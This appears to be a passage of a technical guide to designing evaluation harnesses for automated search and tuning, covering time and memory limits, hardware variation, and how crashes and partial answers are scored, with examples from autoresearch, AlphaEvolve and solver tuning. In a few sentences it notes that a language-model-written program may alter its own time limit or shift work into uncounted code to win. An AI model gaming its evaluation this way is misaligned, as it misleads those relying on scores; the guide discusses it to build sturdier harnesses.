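Lengthening the test runs helps only up to a point. *Balancing Early Performance Sacrifices with Long-Term Gains* (2026) presents a method for choosing the length of warmup, an initial phase in which the learning rate rises gradually. The method uses three shorter runs to predict a good warmup length for a run of 128,000 updates. Increasing the observed part of those runs from 20,000 to 64,000 updates did not steadily improve the choice. The error changed most while the observed part was still short, then levelled off.

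Other settings can also decide what a short run shows. Developers often use small training runs to compare sets of training data, and *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (2025) found that slight changes to the learning rate can make the conclusions inconsistent. It proposes using a tiny learning rate in the small runs. Short tests wrongly favour this kind of rate, but here the runs are meant to rank the data, and developers don't intend to use the rate for the full training.

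### Training models against the clock

In 2026, language-model agents took on searches of this kind. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher and co-founder of OpenAI, released autoresearch, a system in which an agent edits the training code of a small language model, trains the model, and keeps the change if the result improves. In a discussion thread started by simonpure, one commenter says each training run is limited to five minutes. Another quotes a description of the goal as finding "the most optimal model for your platform in that time budget".

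In effect, the agent looks for the model that learns most in five minutes on one particular machine, so speed is part of what it optimizes. The New Guard, a small website, ran 127 such experiments on a laptop with much less graphics memory than Karpathy's setup assumes. It reported that every sophisticated technique made the result worse and that only making the model faster helped. One informal test on weak hardware can't establish much, but the finding makes sense. A slow machine fits few training steps into the limit, so a technique that slows each step has little chance to make up the lost time.

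Ning, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes*, documented more carefully how speed was converted into score. Their agents had to raise a small model's score on the CORE benchmark within a fixed amount of training time. In the original recipe, most of the model's layers attended only to nearby text. That normally saves work, but here those layers ran on slow, general-purpose code. An agent switched them to full attention, which could use a much faster routine, and later proposals used the saved time to train on more text. Over 200 trials, the CORE score rose from 0.1618 to 0.2244, a gain of 38.7%.

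If the harness had limited the amount of training text instead of the time, the faster routine would not have let the model train on more text. The gain is real for anyone who trains on the same machine and software. On a system that already handles short attention windows quickly, the same edit might slow training down, so the value of this shaped solution depends on the setup as well as on the limit.

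Karpathy's gains carried over to longer runs. According to Fortune (2026), the agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 improvements. That is about four minutes per experiment if they ran one at a time. gu-log's *Agents Can Tune Neural Nets Now?* (2026) reports that the changes the agent found on a 12-layer model also worked on a 24-layer one. The time needed to train a model to the level of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, fell from 2.02 to 1.80 hours, or about 11%. Karpathy later wrote on Hacker News that a second round cut it to 1.65 hours, partly through changes to the model's architecture.

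These results show that a bundle of changes found in short runs can still help in runs of nearly two hours, but not that short runs find the best changes for long ones. An edit that does worse in the first few minutes but better after an hour would never have entered the bundle.

*Staged Factorial Screening for Budget-Constrained Micro-Pretraining* (Chavarro Polania, 2026) measured how much the time limit matters, using training code derived from autoresearch. It switched five settings between a low and a high value and trained models for two, five and ten minutes. The numbers below are changes in bits per byte, a measure of prediction error, so a positive number means the high value did worse. The fifth setting had no clear effect at five or ten minutes.

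| Change | 2 minutes | 5 minutes | 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch size doubled | +0.1847 | +0.0818 | +0.0346 |
| 8 layers instead of 6 | +0.1112 | +0.0568 | +0.0180 |
| Wider layers (ratio 72 instead of 48) | +0.1109 | +0.0441 | +0.0059 |
| Higher learning rate (0.05 instead of 0.03) | −0.0597 | −0.0165 | −0.0045 |

The two-minute column comes from a pilot with a single random seed, while the others average over five seeds, but the trend is still clear. Bigger models and bigger batches take longer per update, so they get fewer updates in a short run. The penalty for wider layers nearly disappears between two and ten minutes, so a two-minute search would reject wide models almost automatically.

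The order of individual settings also changed. At two minutes, one combination scored 1.274 and another 1.318, where lower is better. At ten minutes, the first was slightly behind, at 1.0952 to 1.0936, and two other combinations had overtaken both. Each figure is the mean of only two runs, but the repeats differed by much less than the gaps. In later runs of one hour, 12 hours and 24 hours, a larger model did best. Chavarro Polania cautions that the model's extra capacity may explain this result, so these runs don't validate the short screening method.

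### A budget chosen on purpose

AlphaEvolve has a search mode that uses a fixed time budget by design. A call to a language model is slow and expensive, while scoring a mathematical construction often takes a tiny fraction of a second. Georgiev and colleagues therefore ask the model for programs that search for a construction, rather than programs that output one directly. Each program runs for a fixed time, for example 100 seconds, and its score is that of the best construction it finds. One call to the model can lead to millions of quick trials.

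A new program receives the best construction so far and has to improve it. Early on, this favours programs that search broadly. Later, when the construction is good, programs that make small, problem-specific refinements do better. The final result often comes from a chain of specialized heuristics, each starting where the previous one stopped.

The time limit and the rule about the starting point shape these programs, which is what Georgiev and colleagues wanted. They used this mode when they needed a good construction and didn't mind if the search that found it was hard to interpret. The construction is still a well-defined object that anyone can check.

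The same design would suit someone who wanted a reusable search program poorly. The last heuristic in the chain only had to improve a nearly finished construction within 100 seconds, so it might do badly from a random start. A heuristic's score also depends on when it ran in the chain, because an improvement that is easy at the beginning may be impossible later. To compare two heuristics fairly, a designer would have to give both the same starting construction and the same amount of time.

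### Making sure that runs stop

A limit in a configuration file has no effect unless something stops the run. Designers often pass κ to the candidate and rely on it to stop itself. Eggensperger and colleagues found that even commercial solvers sometimes ignore the time limit they receive, which leaves the harness waiting for a run that may never end. A program written by a language model may also be able to change its own limit.

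The usual solution is a wrapper, a small program that starts the candidate, tracks its running time and stops it from outside. But the wrapper can fail too. In the published comparison of SMAC with the rival tuner GGA++ mentioned earlier, a typo in the wrapper made SMAC record solved instances as timeouts.

The wrapper for SMAC started each solver through a shell, the program that interprets typed commands. When time ran out, it sent a kill signal to the shell. The shell stopped, the wrapper reported a timeout, and SMAC moved on to its next candidate, but the solver kept running, sometimes for days. When Eggensperger and colleagues tried to reproduce the experiment with the original wrapper, abandoned solvers piled up until the 16-core machine slowed down and then became unreachable. GGA++ didn't have this problem because it sent its kill signal directly to the solver, so the comparison between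 the two was unfair to SMAC.

To isolate the effect, they used SMAC to tune the solver Cryptominisat with a correct wrapper and with one that left the solver running. They made 80 runs with each, 16 at a time on five machines. At first both wrappers gave equally good results, but then the leftover processes used so much of the machines' capacity that SMAC stopped making progress. The runs were supposed to end after two days, but with the broken wrapper they ended on time on only one of the five machines. A day later, three of the others were still frozen and the fourth could not be reached.

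This fault also distorts the scores before a machine freezes. Each abandoned solver takes processor time from the runs that follow, so a candidate tested late looks slower than an identical one tested early. The search therefore partly favors candidates for being tested earlier. Exploring makes the distortion worse, because each slow candidate the search tries slows the machine for the next one.

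Eggensperger and colleagues recommend a well-tested external tool for enforcing the limit, such as runsolver, which SAT competitions have used for years. It tracks the processes a solver starts and kills them at the limit. It can miss a process that detaches itself, or work that a process starts on another machine. Running each candidate in its own container and destroying the container at the limit also stops detached processes on the same machine.

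They also recommend measuring processor time instead of elapsed time for programs that use a single core, because other jobs on the machine affect it less. The harness still needs a limit on elapsed time, because a candidate that waits for a file or a network reply uses almost no processor time and could otherwise wait forever.

### Adaptive capping

When minimizing runtime, several tuners stop some candidates before the full limit κ, a technique Eggensperger and colleagues call adaptive capping. If the best setting so far solves each instance in 10 seconds and κ is 5,000 seconds, a new setting that is still running after 10 seconds is probably worse. Stopping it then saves up to 4,990 seconds.

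A tuner that caps the time on each instance can reject a setting that is faster overall. Suppose the best setting so far takes 10 seconds on each of five instances, or 50 seconds in total. A new setting takes 12 seconds on one instance and 2 seconds on each of the others, or 20 seconds in total. A cap of 10 seconds per instance stops the new setting on its slow instance and counts that as a failure. A 50-second cap on the running total lets it finish and become the new best. This cap never rejects a setting with a lower total, because the running total can only increase.

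This argument doesn't work when the score is the quality of a solution, because a run that is behind may still catch up. Stopping it early brings back the bias towards settings that improve quickly at first. On OneMax, a tuner that dropped every setting behind after 0.6n steps would drop k = 1.

Adaptive capping also produces time limits that nobody has tested. Eggensperger and colleagues found solvers that round the limit down to a whole number of seconds. This doesn't change a limit of 300 seconds. But once the best setting solves an instance in 0.8 seconds, the tuner passes the solver a cap of 0.8 seconds, the solver rounds it down to zero, and every new setting fails immediately. The tuner can then miss the best setting, and its log will show only ordinary timeouts. To avoid this, the wrapper can pass the solver a limit rounded up to the next second and enforce the exact limit itself.

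If a solver ignores the shortened limit and uses the original one, the results stay correct, but the tuning takes much longer. Whatever limits the tuner uses during the search, the final comparison should give every candidate the same full limit κ.

### Choosing κ

If the real deadline is too long for thousands of test runs, or there isn't one, the designer has to find a limit that is short enough for that many runs but still gives useful information.

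Eggensperger and colleagues suggest choosing the instances and the limit together, so that the starting configuration solves roughly 75% or more of the training instances. In the Clasp experiment described earlier, it solved 82% with a limit of 300 seconds. The rule guards against what happened with the time-based tuner on OneMax, where no run finished and the tuner could not tell the candidates apart.

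To apply the test, the designer can run the starting configuration once on every instance with a generous limit and sort the runtimes. Suppose the delivery company's first planner finishes 40 of 100 regions within 10 seconds, 75 within 45 seconds and 90 within four minutes. The ten-second limit fails the test badly, and 45 seconds is the shortest limit that passes.

Keeping the ten-second limit and removing the regions that time out would save time on instances that no candidate can solve, but it would also push the training set towards easy cases, as Eggensperger and colleagues warn. A region that the first planner can't finish may be where a better planner would show its advantage.

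The 75% rule makes sure that the runs carry information, but it doesn't ensure that the ranking stays the same at a longer limit. On OneMax, for example, the fitness-based score separates the settings at 0.2n steps but picks one that performs badly in long runs.

A longer limit also leaves time to evaluate fewer settings. Hall and colleagues give the total tuning time as the product of the number of settings evaluated, the number of instances, the runs per instance and the limit κ. If most runs use the whole limit, doubling κ therefore halves the number of settings a fixed budget allows. Eggensperger and colleagues' rule of thumb is a total budget of at least 200 to 1,000 times the default configuration's average runtime, or roughly 3 to 17 hours if that average is 60 seconds. When that much time isn't available, using easier instances or a score that credits partial progress may be better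 than cutting κ until most runs fail.

A harness can give partial credit when an unfinished run already has a usable answer. For example, a route planner can report its best route so far, and the harness can score the route's length. A solver that decides whether a formula is satisfiable usually has no comparable partial answer, so its designer has to rely on finished runs.

For algorithms that keep improving an answer, scoring at several time limits takes little extra computation. The harness can record the time and quality of every improvement during one long run, then read off the result at any shorter limit. If the same candidate leads at 10, 30 and 100 seconds, the choice of κ hardly matters. If the leader changes, the designer can report a winner for each limit.

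This shortcut fails for candidates that are given their time limit. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026) tested Malena, an agent for machine-learning engineering, with different time budgets. The prompts were nearly identical apart from the stated limit and the reminders of the time left. At the same elapsed time, the agent's results differed considerably between budgets, which suggests that it explored more or less depending on the stated limit. A solver that receives κ as an input can behave the same way. Such candidates need a separate run for each limit.

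The winner can also change when the limit is a number of tokens, the pieces of text that a language model produces. *Who Thinks Best Depends on How Long You Let Them* (2026) found that the best model changed with the token limit on all three benchmarks tested. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, LLaMA-3.3 70B was best at 256 tokens, but the smaller GPT-OSS 20B led from 512 to 4,096 tokens.

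The effects of design choices around an agent are just as sensitive to the time limit. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) compared an agent that kept its experience from earlier tasks with one that started each task afresh, at 15, 30 and 60 minutes per task. With longer limits, experience improved the final result less but the first solution more. The exact sizes of these effects are uncertain because there were only three repetitions per limit, but a designer who tested only one limit would have missed the pattern.

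Another option is to score the average quality over the whole run instead of only the final result. This score is less sensitive to small changes in κ, but it adds a preference for early progress. On OneMax, the mean-field estimate puts the switch from k = 3 to k = 1 at 0.76n steps if only the final result counts, and at about 1.39n steps if the average number of wrong bits over the run counts. A dispatcher who may have to interrupt the planner at any moment would want to favor early progress, but a company that always lets it finish overnight would not.

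Chavarro Polania recommends working in stages, with short runs to find the settings that do serious harm and repeated, longer runs to choose among the rest. This saves a lot of computing, but a short run can make a setting look worse than it would in a longer one. In the table of penalties, larger batches and larger models were the most harmful changes at two minutes, but most of that harm was gone at ten. A setting that may help only in longer runs should get at least one before the designer rules it out.

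The same trade-off arises when a designer has to divide an optimizing agent's time. *Infrathon* (2026) compared one long run with the best of two or four shorter runs that used the same total computing time, on tasks that involved speeding up software that trains and runs AI models. The long run scored higher in 9 of 12 comparisons, including all four on complete systems. On operators, the small routines that do the basic calculations, the best of four short runs reached 102.6% of the long run's score. In a separate set of 150 runs, 90% still improved in their second half. The typical late gain was only about 3%, but 33 runs gained more than 10%, and stopping them halfway would have missed those gains.

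## Setting the memory limit and choosing the machine

Many programs run faster when they store results instead of computing them again. A memory limit caps how much a candidate program can store, so a search under a tight limit tends to find programs that recompute. Similarly, a search over machine-learning models can't select one whose training needs more memory than the limit allows, however accurate it would have been.

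### A planner that stores its travel times

Suppose the delivery company's search produces two planners that find identical routes for a region of 30,000 addresses. The first computes the travel time between every pair of addresses once and keeps the results in a table. The table has 30,000² = 900 million entries of 8 bytes each, so it takes 7.2 GB, and the rest of the program takes 0.3 GB. The second planner computes each travel time whenever it is needed.

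| Planner | Peak memory | Result at 8 GB | Result at 4 GB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stores travel times | 7.5 GB | 20 seconds | Out of memory |
| Recomputes travel times | 0.3 GB | 90 seconds | 90 seconds |

The storing planner wins easily at 8 GB and fails at 4 GB. A version with 4-byte entries would fit under the lower limit, since it would need only 3.9 GB. But a search would most likely reach that version by editing the original, and with a 4 GB limit, a harness that discards failed programs would already have removed the original.

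The size of the test regions also affects which planner is chosen. With 20,000 addresses, the table shrinks to 3.2 GB and the storing planner passes with a 4 GB limit. A company that tests only on regions of that size would choose the storing planner, which would then run out of memory on the first region with 30,000 addresses.

### What counts as memory

Beyer, Löwe and Wendler (2017), in *Reliable benchmarking*, define a program's memory use as its peak, the smallest amount with which it could run and give the same result. Common measures can differ greatly from this peak. A program's address space includes memory it has reserved but never used. Its resident set, the part currently in RAM, leaves out anything the operating system has moved to disk. The standard Linux command for setting limits, ulimit, applies them to each process separately, so a program that starts four processes can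 use four times the limit.

The storing planner shows how large the errors can be:

| What the harness counts | Version of the planner | Counted | Really used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Address space | Reserves a table for 50,000 addresses, fills it for 30,000 | Over 20 GB | 7.5 GB |
| Each process separately | Splits the table among four processes | About 2 GB each | About 8 GB |
| The sum over all processes | Four processes share one table | About 30 GB | About 8 GB |
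| Processes, but not files held in RAM | Writes the table to a temporary file in RAM | 0.3 GB | 7.5 GB |

Under a 4 GB limit, the planner that splits its table and the planner that writes its table to a file would both pass, even though they use about twice that much memory. A search would then favour these designs because of a counting error.

Some systems keep temporary files in memory, which is easy to overlook. In 2017, Beyer and colleagues advised against such RAM disks because the files on them were neither measured nor counted towards the limit. Their current benchmarking tool, BenchExec, keeps temporary files in memory by default, but according to *Reliable Benchmarking* (Wendler, Beyer and Löwe, 2026), these files now count towards the limit. The cloud provider Scaleway warns in its help page *My container runs out of memory (OOM)* that writing too much to the temporary directory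 can crash a container. Moving a harness to another system can therefore change which candidates fail, even if the limit stays the same.

A harness that reads memory use at intervals can miss a short peak. It should instead have the operating system track the peak for all of a run's processes together, counting shared memory once. It should also stop every process in the run at the limit, because if the system kills only the process that went over, the main program may keep restarting it.

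Leaving out the limit doesn't avoid these problems, because a candidate can then use whatever memory is free, and that amount depends on what else is running on the machine. Some solvers also accept a memory allowance as a parameter. Eggensperger and colleagues advise against letting a tuner change it, because that changes the problem. They also found that some solvers ignored the limit they were given.

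### Memory and coding agents

Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) measured how resource limits affect language-model agents that write and run code. Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark for such agents, recommends an amount of memory and processor capacity for each task. Anthropic ran the same model under six settings, from strict enforcement of these amounts to no cap. The success rate was 6 percentage points higher with no cap than under strict enforcement.

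Raising the allowance to three times the recommended amount cut infrastructure failures from 5.8% to 2.1% of tasks but didn't clearly change the success rate, because most of the runs that had crashed would have failed anyway. Removing the cap cut these failures by only another 1.6 points, but success rose by almost 4 points. The agents were now solving tasks with methods that the tighter limits had ruled out. On a task that involved fitting a Bayesian network, for example, some models began by installing several large Python packages, and under a tight limit they ran out of memory before writing any of the solution. Other models wrote the mathematics from scratch with Python's standard library, which needed much less memory.

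These settings covered processor capacity as well as memory, so the 6 points don't measure the effect of memory alone. In a separate experiment on 227 problems from SWE-bench, a benchmark of software repairs, Anthropic varied only the RAM. Five times as much RAM raised the score by 1.54 points, averaged over ten attempts per problem. A single run would not reliably show an effect that small. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus) reports that across 60,000 agent runs on a version of SWE-bench, single-run scores varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on the run.

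The evidence on memory is thinner than the evidence on time. Hall and colleagues proved that a time limit can change which setting a tuner returns, and Chavarro Polania scored the same training settings under several limits. Anthropic's study compares one agent under different allowances, which doesn't show how a whole search would respond. In *A Critical Assessment of Benchmark Comparison in Planning*, Howe and Dahlman (2002) came close to a controlled test by running 13 planning programs on two machines, one with twice the memory and more than twice the processor speed of the other. Each program solved at most 13 fewer of the 504 problems on the weaker machine. But the larger machine had only 256 MB, and they suspected that a difference might appear only with 1 GB or more. They considered but rejected an artificial memory limit, partly because they saw no fair way to impose one on programs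 in different languages.

A designer who wants to know whether memory affects a particular search has to test it. Rescoring the leading candidates with half and double the memory takes little compute, but it can't recover candidates that the search has already discarded. Recovering those requires a second search under a higher limit.

### Hard limits, soft limits and headroom

Linux can set a hard and a soft memory limit on a group of processes. Going over the hard limit can get processes killed, while going over the soft limit slows the group down as the system tries to reclaim memory. *AgentCgroup* (Zheng, Yang et al., 2026) tested an extended form of the soft limit by replaying the memory use of three coding-agent runs at 50 times the original speed. Together the runs needed about 1,233 MB but had 1,100 MB. Without the new controls, the system killed one of the three runs. With them, it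 slowed the two low-priority runs instead, and all three finished. The high-priority run took 2.8% longer.

This was one small test meant to keep agents running, whereas a search has to compare them. If the harness scores runtime, slowing a candidate down because of its memory use worsens its measured time and may push it over the time limit κ. The size of that penalty depends on how the system reclaims memory, not on what memory is worth to the user.

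A designer can instead add a soft penalty for memory use to the scoring formula. If each gigabyte adds λ seconds to the score, the storing planner scores 20 + 7.5λ and the recomputing one scores 90 + 0.3λ. The storing planner has the better score as long as λ is below about 9.7 seconds per gigabyte. A penalty suits a company that rents memory by the gigabyte. If the planner has to run on a device with 4 GB, a hard limit is the better model. Even with a penalty, the harness needs a hard limit to protect the machine, and the designer still has to decide how to score a run that goes out of memory.

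Any hard limit should leave room for short peaks. In the most extreme run that Zheng and colleagues recorded, an agent used 264 MB on average but 4,060 MB at its peak. Such bursts typically lasted one or two seconds. Memory use can also build up when an agent repeats the same test, so a limit that is high enough for the first attempt may be too low for later ones.

Anthropic's strictest setting left no room for brief peaks, because it killed a container as soon as its memory use exceeded the guaranteed amount. Anthropic recommends setting the guaranteed amount and the kill threshold separately, far enough apart to absorb brief peaks but close enough that scores at the two levels differ only by noise. On Terminal-Bench, a threshold of three times the recommended amount met this test.

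That multiplier would be a poor rule for a search that starts from a program that uses little memory. If the company began with the recomputing planner and allowed three times its peak memory use, the limit would be 0.9 GB, and the search could never find a planner that stores its travel times. Basing the limit on the memory of the machine that will run the result is safer.

### When a different machine changes the winner

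Two machines can rank candidates differently even with identical limits. Eggensperger and colleagues used SMAC to tune three SAT solvers on Amazon's cloud (AWS) and again on a cluster at the University of Freiburg. Both systems had the same version of Linux and allowed each run 3 GB of memory. The processors differed in speed and in the size of their cache, the small, fast memory that SAT solvers rely on heavily. The table gives PAR-10 in seconds, with each solver's rank in brackets. Scores can be compared only within one system.

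| Solver | Tuned and tested on AWS | Tuned and tested on the cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Minisat-HACK-999ED | 187 (1st) | 205 (2nd) |
| Clasp | 215 (2nd) | 193 (1st) |
| Lingeling | 231 (3rd) | 208 (3rd) |

Someone who tuned on AWS would choose Minisat-HACK-999ED, while someone who tuned on the cluster would choose Clasp. Eggensperger and colleagues caution that each score is the best of 12 tuning runs, which varies a lot, so the exact numbers might change if they repeated the experiment. They couldn't afford to repeat it on AWS. The tuner also ran separately on each system, so some of the difference may come from the settings it happened to find.

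They therefore took the settings found on AWS and tested them on the cluster, where Minisat-HACK-999ED fell from first place to last. This is stronger evidence than the table because only the machine changed. Not every solver is this sensitive, and an earlier preliminary study had found that settings tuned in the cloud could work well elsewhere. Eggensperger and colleagues recommend checking several settings on both the tuning machine and the one that will run the result.

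Even the length of a file path can affect runtime. During SMAC's development, a comparison with ParamILS gave one tuner the full path to each problem file and the other a shorter, relative path. This changed the measured runtimes of a solver from the UBCSAT collection by up to 20%, although the solver took exactly the same number of search steps. The solver stored its command line in memory next to its working data, so a longer path shifted the data and changed how often the processor had to wait for it.

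The difference was reproducible, so repeating the runs would not have exposed this error. The command line also contains the parameter values, so a setting could in principle look faster because of the number of characters in its values. A simple check is to score the finalists again from a directory with a longer name.

### Exclusive or shared machines

Running many candidates at once shortens a search but makes them compete for the same hardware. Beyer and colleagues measured this effect with CPAchecker, a program that checks C code for errors. Two runs sharing one physical core used 53% more processor time than two runs on separate cores. Runs also used 22% more processor time when eight ran on separate cores of one chip than when one ran alone, because the eight shared a cache and the connection to memory. Measuring processor time instead of elapsed time therefore only partly protects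 a candidate's measurement from the effects of other runs.

The damage is greatest when the time limit is short. In *Complications for Computational Experiments from Modern Processors*, Fichte, Hecher and colleagues (2021) ran one SAT solver on the same 200 formulas on a laptop processor with six physical cores, changing only the number of parallel runs.

| Parallel runs | Solved within 1 minute | Solved within 25 minutes | Length of the experiment |
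|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 132 | 193 | 7.4 hours |
| 4 | 120 | 192 | 2.5 hours |
| 8 | 98 | 190 | 1.8 hours |
| 14 | 70 | 184 | 1.5 hours |

Doing four runs in parallel cut the experiment to a third of its length and, with a 25-minute limit, reduced the number of formulas solved by only one. With a one-minute limit, going from one run at a time to 14 nearly halved the number solved. Part of the slowdown occurred because the processor lowered its speed as more cores became busy. When other people also use the machine, runtimes commonly differ by 30% or more.

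Splitting the shared cache among runs is a compromise between giving each run its own machine and letting runs share one fully. In *Parallel Empirical Evaluations*, Fichte, Geibinger and colleagues (2024) give each run its own section of the cache so that one solver can't push out another's data. Each run has less cache and may be slower, but its runtime is more predictable. They report that this reduced the variation in runtime to one second on most instances.

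Some variation remains even on a quiet machine. Marr (2026) describes two ways to deal with it. One is to collect many runs and treat the spread as part of the result. The other is to fix the conditions, for example by tying each run to particular cores and holding the processor's speed constant. Fixed conditions make small differences easier to detect, but a candidate may be faster only under those conditions. A search can use a fixed setup for most comparisons and test the finalists under more varied ones. On a shared machine, runs of the candidates being compared should alternate, so that a busy hour slows them all.

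### Counting operations instead of seconds

A harness can avoid much of this noise by counting operations, such as search steps or memory accesses. In the UBCSAT case, a step count would have removed the 20% difference. Runs that last only milliseconds are hard to time accurately, so Eggensperger and colleagues recommend counting operations for them where possible, provided that the count closely tracks runtime.

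The processor's own counts are not perfectly repeatable. In *Non-Determinism and Overcount on Modern Hardware Performance Counter Implementations*, Weaver, Terpstra and Moore (2021) found that counts of completed instructions, which should be exact, varied between runs and were too high, even under strictly controlled conditions. A counter inside the program avoids this problem if the program is deterministic, but it covers only the operations its author chose to count.

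This matters most when candidates do different amounts of work per operation. The two route planners compare the same routes, so a harness that counted comparisons would score them equally, although one takes 20 seconds and the other 90. Step counts are safer when a tuner changes parameters that don't affect how long a step takes. A language model that rewrites the program, however, can move work from the counted steps into the uncounted code around them. The final ranking should therefore use seconds, measured on the kind of machine that will run the winner.

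## Deciding what crashes and wrong answers score

The scoring formula given earlier needs one value for a crash and another for a wrong answer. PAR-k sets only the penalty for a timeout, so the designer has to choose these two separately, and the choice can decide which candidate wins. A harness can leave a failed run out of the average, repeat it, charge a fixed penalty, give the whole candidate the worst possible score, or give credit for the part that worked.

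Suppose the delivery company tests two planners on 100 regions. The cautious planner takes 60 seconds on every region. The bold planner takes 20 seconds on 95 regions and crashes after one second on the other five.

| Rule for a crashed run | Bold planner | Cautious planner | What the rule favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave it out of the average | 20 s | 60 s | Failing on difficult regions |
| Count the time until the crash | 19.05 s | 60 s | Crashing quickly |
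| Repeat it until it succeeds | 20 s, if the crashes are random | 60 s | Speed, however unreliable |
| Count it as 600 s | 49 s | 60 s | Speed, if crashes are rare |
| Count it as 3,000 s | 169 s | 60 s | Reliability |
| Give the candidate the worst score | Worst score | 60 s | Never failing at all |
| Rank by regions completed, then by speed | 95 regions | 100 regions | Completing more regions, however slowly |

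With a fixed penalty, the bold planner wins if the penalty for a crash is less than 820 seconds. For the company, a failure is as bad as 36,000 seconds of computing, so it should use the cautious planner today. But if the crashes come from one faulty line, the bold planner is the better program to edit. The search uses the score to pick both the final winner and the parents of new candidates. A program that crashes shouldn't win, but it can be an excellent parent, so a scoring rule that suits one purpose may be wrong for the other.

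### Leaving runs out and repeating them

A scorer rewards failure when it leaves crashes or timeouts out of the average. The same thing can happen within a single output if the scorer measures only the parts that are present. An appendix to *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* lists outputs that scorers accepted on several systems tasks, including a schedule that covered 3 of 300 transactions and a server that answered 2% of its requests.

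The damage depended on whether such a program scored highest. The transaction-scheduling task lost its headline result after the correction. In a task about broadcasting data between cloud regions, two programs sent no data, but neither had ever held the top score, so they did not affect the result. Most of these faults were found only when someone reran the programs, which is a good reason to store the winning code along with its score. The scorer can prevent the problem by dividing by the number of items the task requires instead of the number the candidate returned.

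Repeating a run makes sense when the harness or the machine caused the failure. Eggensperger and colleagues describe clusters on which one machine wrote a file that was missing or empty when another tried to read it. A second attempt often worked. In other cases, hundreds of parallel tuning runs overloaded a shared file system, and single solver runs took 100 or even 200 times as long as they should have. A harness would record many of those runs as timeouts and count them against the candidate. Writing temporary files to each machine's local disk prevented some of these problems, which is better than repeating runs on an overloaded system.

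A harness that reruns a program after every crash hides real unreliability. If a planner crashes at random in 30% of its runs and the harness allows two repeats, all three attempts fail only 2.7% of the time. A dispatcher who runs the planner once still has a 30% chance of a crash. To tell whether the machine or the candidate program caused a crash, the harness can run a reference program with a known result on the same machine. If the reference fails too, the harness should rerun the candidate. Otherwise, it should count the crash.

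### The worst possible score

*Evolving Executable Pipeline Programs for AutoML with Language Models* (2026) describes a search with the strictest rule. Its candidates are programs that prepare data and train a model on it. The harness tests each one on several folds (different splits of the same data) and allows one hour for the whole evaluation, or four for heavy tasks. If any fold crashes, runs out of time, or produces invalid predictions or a score that isn't a finite number, the candidate gets the worst fitness.

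This prevents a candidate from gaining by failing on a difficult fold, but it also gives a program with one small fault the same score as one that doesn't start. The harness partly compensates by sending the language model the first error message and the line of code that caused it. The model can then repair the program, even though the score doesn't show what went wrong.

The rule works badly when every candidate fails, because they all tie. *Is Evolution Worth Its Tokens?* (2026) found this in runs of a search method called FlashEvolve on a programming problem. Programs that passed none of the public test cases scored zero. In all nine runs that ended with zero, the first program the search kept as its best had passed no cases, and it stayed the best because later failures only tied with it. The language model could write a valid program for this problem, so the fault lay in the search.

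An obvious remedy is to build on the best program only once it has passed at least one case. In a follow-up test, this produced a valid program in two of three runs, while the ordinary method had done so in all three under the same conditions. Three runs are too few to show that the remedy does harm, but they give no evidence that it helps.

### Partial credit

The other way to break these ties is to score failures by how close they came to working. Google Cloud's *Evaluator implementation patterns*, a guide to writing evaluators for AlphaEvolve, recommends this for programs that run but don't fully work. A program that passes four of five tests should score 0.8 instead of None, because AlphaEvolve ignores programs that score None.

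The guide recommends a score of −10,000 or −100,000 for programs that fail basic validation, such as a syntax check or a security review, and AlphaEvolve ignores these programs too. The harness should also record the type of failure. AlphaEvolve doesn't use that record to guide the search, but a person can use it afterwards to find out what went wrong.

The guide recommends soft penalties even for hard constraints, with penalties that grow with the candidate's distance from satisfying them. Suppose the delivery company's drivers may each work at most 480 minutes. One planner covers the city with 20 vans, but one of its drivers works 482 minutes. Another uses 25 vans and keeps every shift under 400 minutes. If any violation brings the worst score, the search discards the first planner and breeds from the second, so later candidates start far from the limit. The best plans probably use most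 of the 480 minutes, and a small edit to the first planner might have produced one.

Partial credit can rank a broken program above a working one if both are scored on the same scale. Suppose a planner that passes every test receives a score between 0 and 1 for the quality of its routes, while a broken planner receives the share of tests it passes. A valid planner with a score of 0.75 then ranks below a broken one that scores 0.8 for passing four of five tests. A simple fix is to give broken planners scores below zero, for example the share of tests passed minus one. Passing four of five tests then scores −0.2, which is higher than the −1 for passing none but lower than any valid planner's score.

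Georgiev and colleagues used a penalty with the same property when searching for the largest set of whole numbers between 1 and N in which every pair satisfies a certain rule. The score was the size of the set divided by N, minus the number of pairs that broke the rule. The size divided by N can't exceed 1, so a single bad pair brings the score down to zero or below, and any positive score must belong to a valid set. A set with two bad pairs still scores better than a set of the same size with 20.

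A high partial score doesn't mean that a full solution exists. In another problem, AlphaEvolve had to place 2^(k−2) + 1 points in the plane so that no k of them form a convex polygon with k corners. The score depended on the number of such polygons. For every k up to 8, AlphaEvolve found an arrangement with only one, which is one away from the goal. But for k = 6, mathematicians had already proved that any 17 points contain at least one convex hexagon, so no valid arrangement of that size exists.

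### Good solutions close to a limit

In many mathematical problems, the best valid solutions are only one step from being invalid. *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) studies one such problem, which is to put as many ones as possible into a grid of zeros and ones without creating three rows and three columns that meet only in ones. In a grid with the most ones allowed, adding another anywhere breaks the rule.

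The search scores a valid grid by its number of ones, then doubles the reward if the grid matches the best known number and quadruples it if the grid exceeds that number. A grid with any violations gets −1. Under this rule alone, a grid that beat the record but contained one violation would score worse than an almost empty valid grid.

To keep such near misses useful, every program returns two grids. The harness scores the first strictly and the second more generously. The second grid's reward rises as its violations fall below the number expected for a grid with that many ones. A program can therefore use its second grid to explore beyond the limit without risking the score of its first. Only the first grid can set a record, so the generous scoring never causes an invalid answer to be accepted.

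A continuous score can help in the same way. Georgiev and colleagues asked AlphaEvolve to arrange seven infinitely long cylinders of radius 1 so that each touches all the others. Two such cylinders touch when their axes are exactly 2 apart, so they scored each arrangement by adding up the squared differences between 2 and the distance between the axes for every pair. AlphaEvolve reduced this error to about 10⁻²³ in two hours. Georgiev and colleagues report that the continuous score made the search faster and more successful. They could have counted the touching cylinders and given illegal arrangements a score of minus infinity, but then an arrangement with tiny gaps would have scored no better than one with wide gaps.

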